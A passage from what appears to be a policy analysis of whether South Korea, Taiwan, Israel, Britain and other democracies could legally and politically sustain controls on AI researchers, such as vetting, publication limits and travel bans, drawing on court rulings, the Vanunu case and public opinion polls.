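| South Korea | Unlikely: 1996 ruling on film censorship | Likely: 2022 strategic industries law | Likely for suspects: Immigration Act, Article 4 | Unlikely outside an emergency: 2018 rulings on phone tracking |
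| Taiwan | Unlikely: Interpretation 744 (2017) | Likely: Civil Service Employment Act, Article 4 | Likely: 2022 law on travel to China | Unlikely: Interpretation 603 (2005) |
| Israel | Possible: *Schnitzer* (1989) | Likely: General Security Service Law (2002) | Likely: 1948 exit regulations | Possible: General Security Service Law (2002) |

Vetting is the control most likely to last everywhere, because it affects limited groups of people who chose their jobs. Its legal basis is strongest for government work. Only South Korea's law is mainly about private industry, and it relies on contracts between companies and their specialists. The other countries would probably need new laws to vet everyone at private AI companies.

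Britain's Export Control Act protects ordinary scientific publication unless a restriction is necessary. Parliament could remove that protection, whereas American or German politicians would have to amend their constitutions or persuade judges to reinterpret them. The Investigatory Powers Act already lets British agencies collect communications in bulk, with approval from a minister and a judicial commissioner.

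Taiwan's Constitutional Court struck down a rule requiring all adults to give fingerprints to get an identity card. It also held that the government could not require approval of cosmetics advertisements before publication. The same reasoning would apply even more strongly to scientific papers. But these protections depend on the court being able to function. In December 2024 parliament required at least ten justices to take part in a ruling, although only eight were in office. The court issued no judgments for about a year, until five justices declared the new rule invalid.

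Israel has the strongest record of sustaining controls on what people say and where they go. Its military censor can block articles on security, though the Supreme Court held in *Schnitzer* that the censor must be nearly certain of serious harm. Mordechai Vanunu, a former nuclear technician, spent 18 years in prison for revealing details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission, and it renewed the restrictions year after year. These restrictions are probably the closest democratic precedent for restraining an AI researcher indefinitely because of what they know.

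### What people tell pollsters

Polls show strong support for regulating AI. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent preferred to keep the rules, while 9% preferred faster development.

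The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute has an interest in the result, but Gallup's findings point the same way.

Neither question mentioned searching computers, vetting researchers or stopping them from publishing. Respondents probably imagined rules for large companies, so their answers don't show whether they would accept surveillance of people.

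The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a British survey of 3,513 people in March 2025. Laws and regulation would make 72% of them more comfortable with AI, but 83% were worried about public bodies sharing their data with private companies to train it. Many of the same people must therefore want both tighter regulation and more privacy.

Polls can also find high support for government security measures without mentioning surveillance. *76 Pct of Japanese Back Greater Govt Role in Cybersecurity* (November 2026) reported widespread approval for more government protection against hackers, which doesn't imply the same support for letting officials inspect people's laptops. In 2023, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked 2,000 Americans about putting government cameras in every home to reduce abuse and other crime, and only 14% were in favour.

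Support can also fall sharply once a government proposes a specific scheme. In June 2025 the pollster More in Common found that 53% of Britons favoured digital identity cards and 19% opposed them. In September Keir Starmer, an unpopular prime minister, announced that people would need a digital identity to prove their right to work. Support soon fell to 31% and opposition rose to 45%. Nearly 3 million people signed a petition against the plan, and in January 2026 the government dropped the compulsory part.

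Trust in governments to regulate AI also varies between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. Israelis might therefore be more patient with the controls at first, but the British example suggests that their patience could disappear once the controls affected them.

### Whether lasting is a virtue

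A country's ability to sustain a control is no reason to adopt it. Vanunu's restrictions have lasted partly because he has few ways to fight them, and China may keep its travel controls longer than any democracy could. If a control is unjust or useless, it does more harm the longer it lasts. The phone-records programme, for example, would have done less harm if it had collapsed in 2003.

Supporters of durable controls can reply that a control likely to collapse protects no one. If a halt on AI research ended after five years, researchers could start again with faster chips, and everyone would have given up some freedom only for a delay. This is a good argument against relying on broad monitoring in the United States or Germany, where courts would probably stop it before it achieved much.

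But a short control can protect people if someone uses the time to reduce the danger. The NSA's pause on cryptography research could do so if companies replace vulnerable encryption before attackers learn to break it. A temporary ban on publishing a dangerous learning algorithm would need a similar purpose, such as giving developers time to learn how to make the resulting AI safe. Otherwise, the algorithm would be just as dangerous when the ban ended, and more people might have discovered it for themselves.
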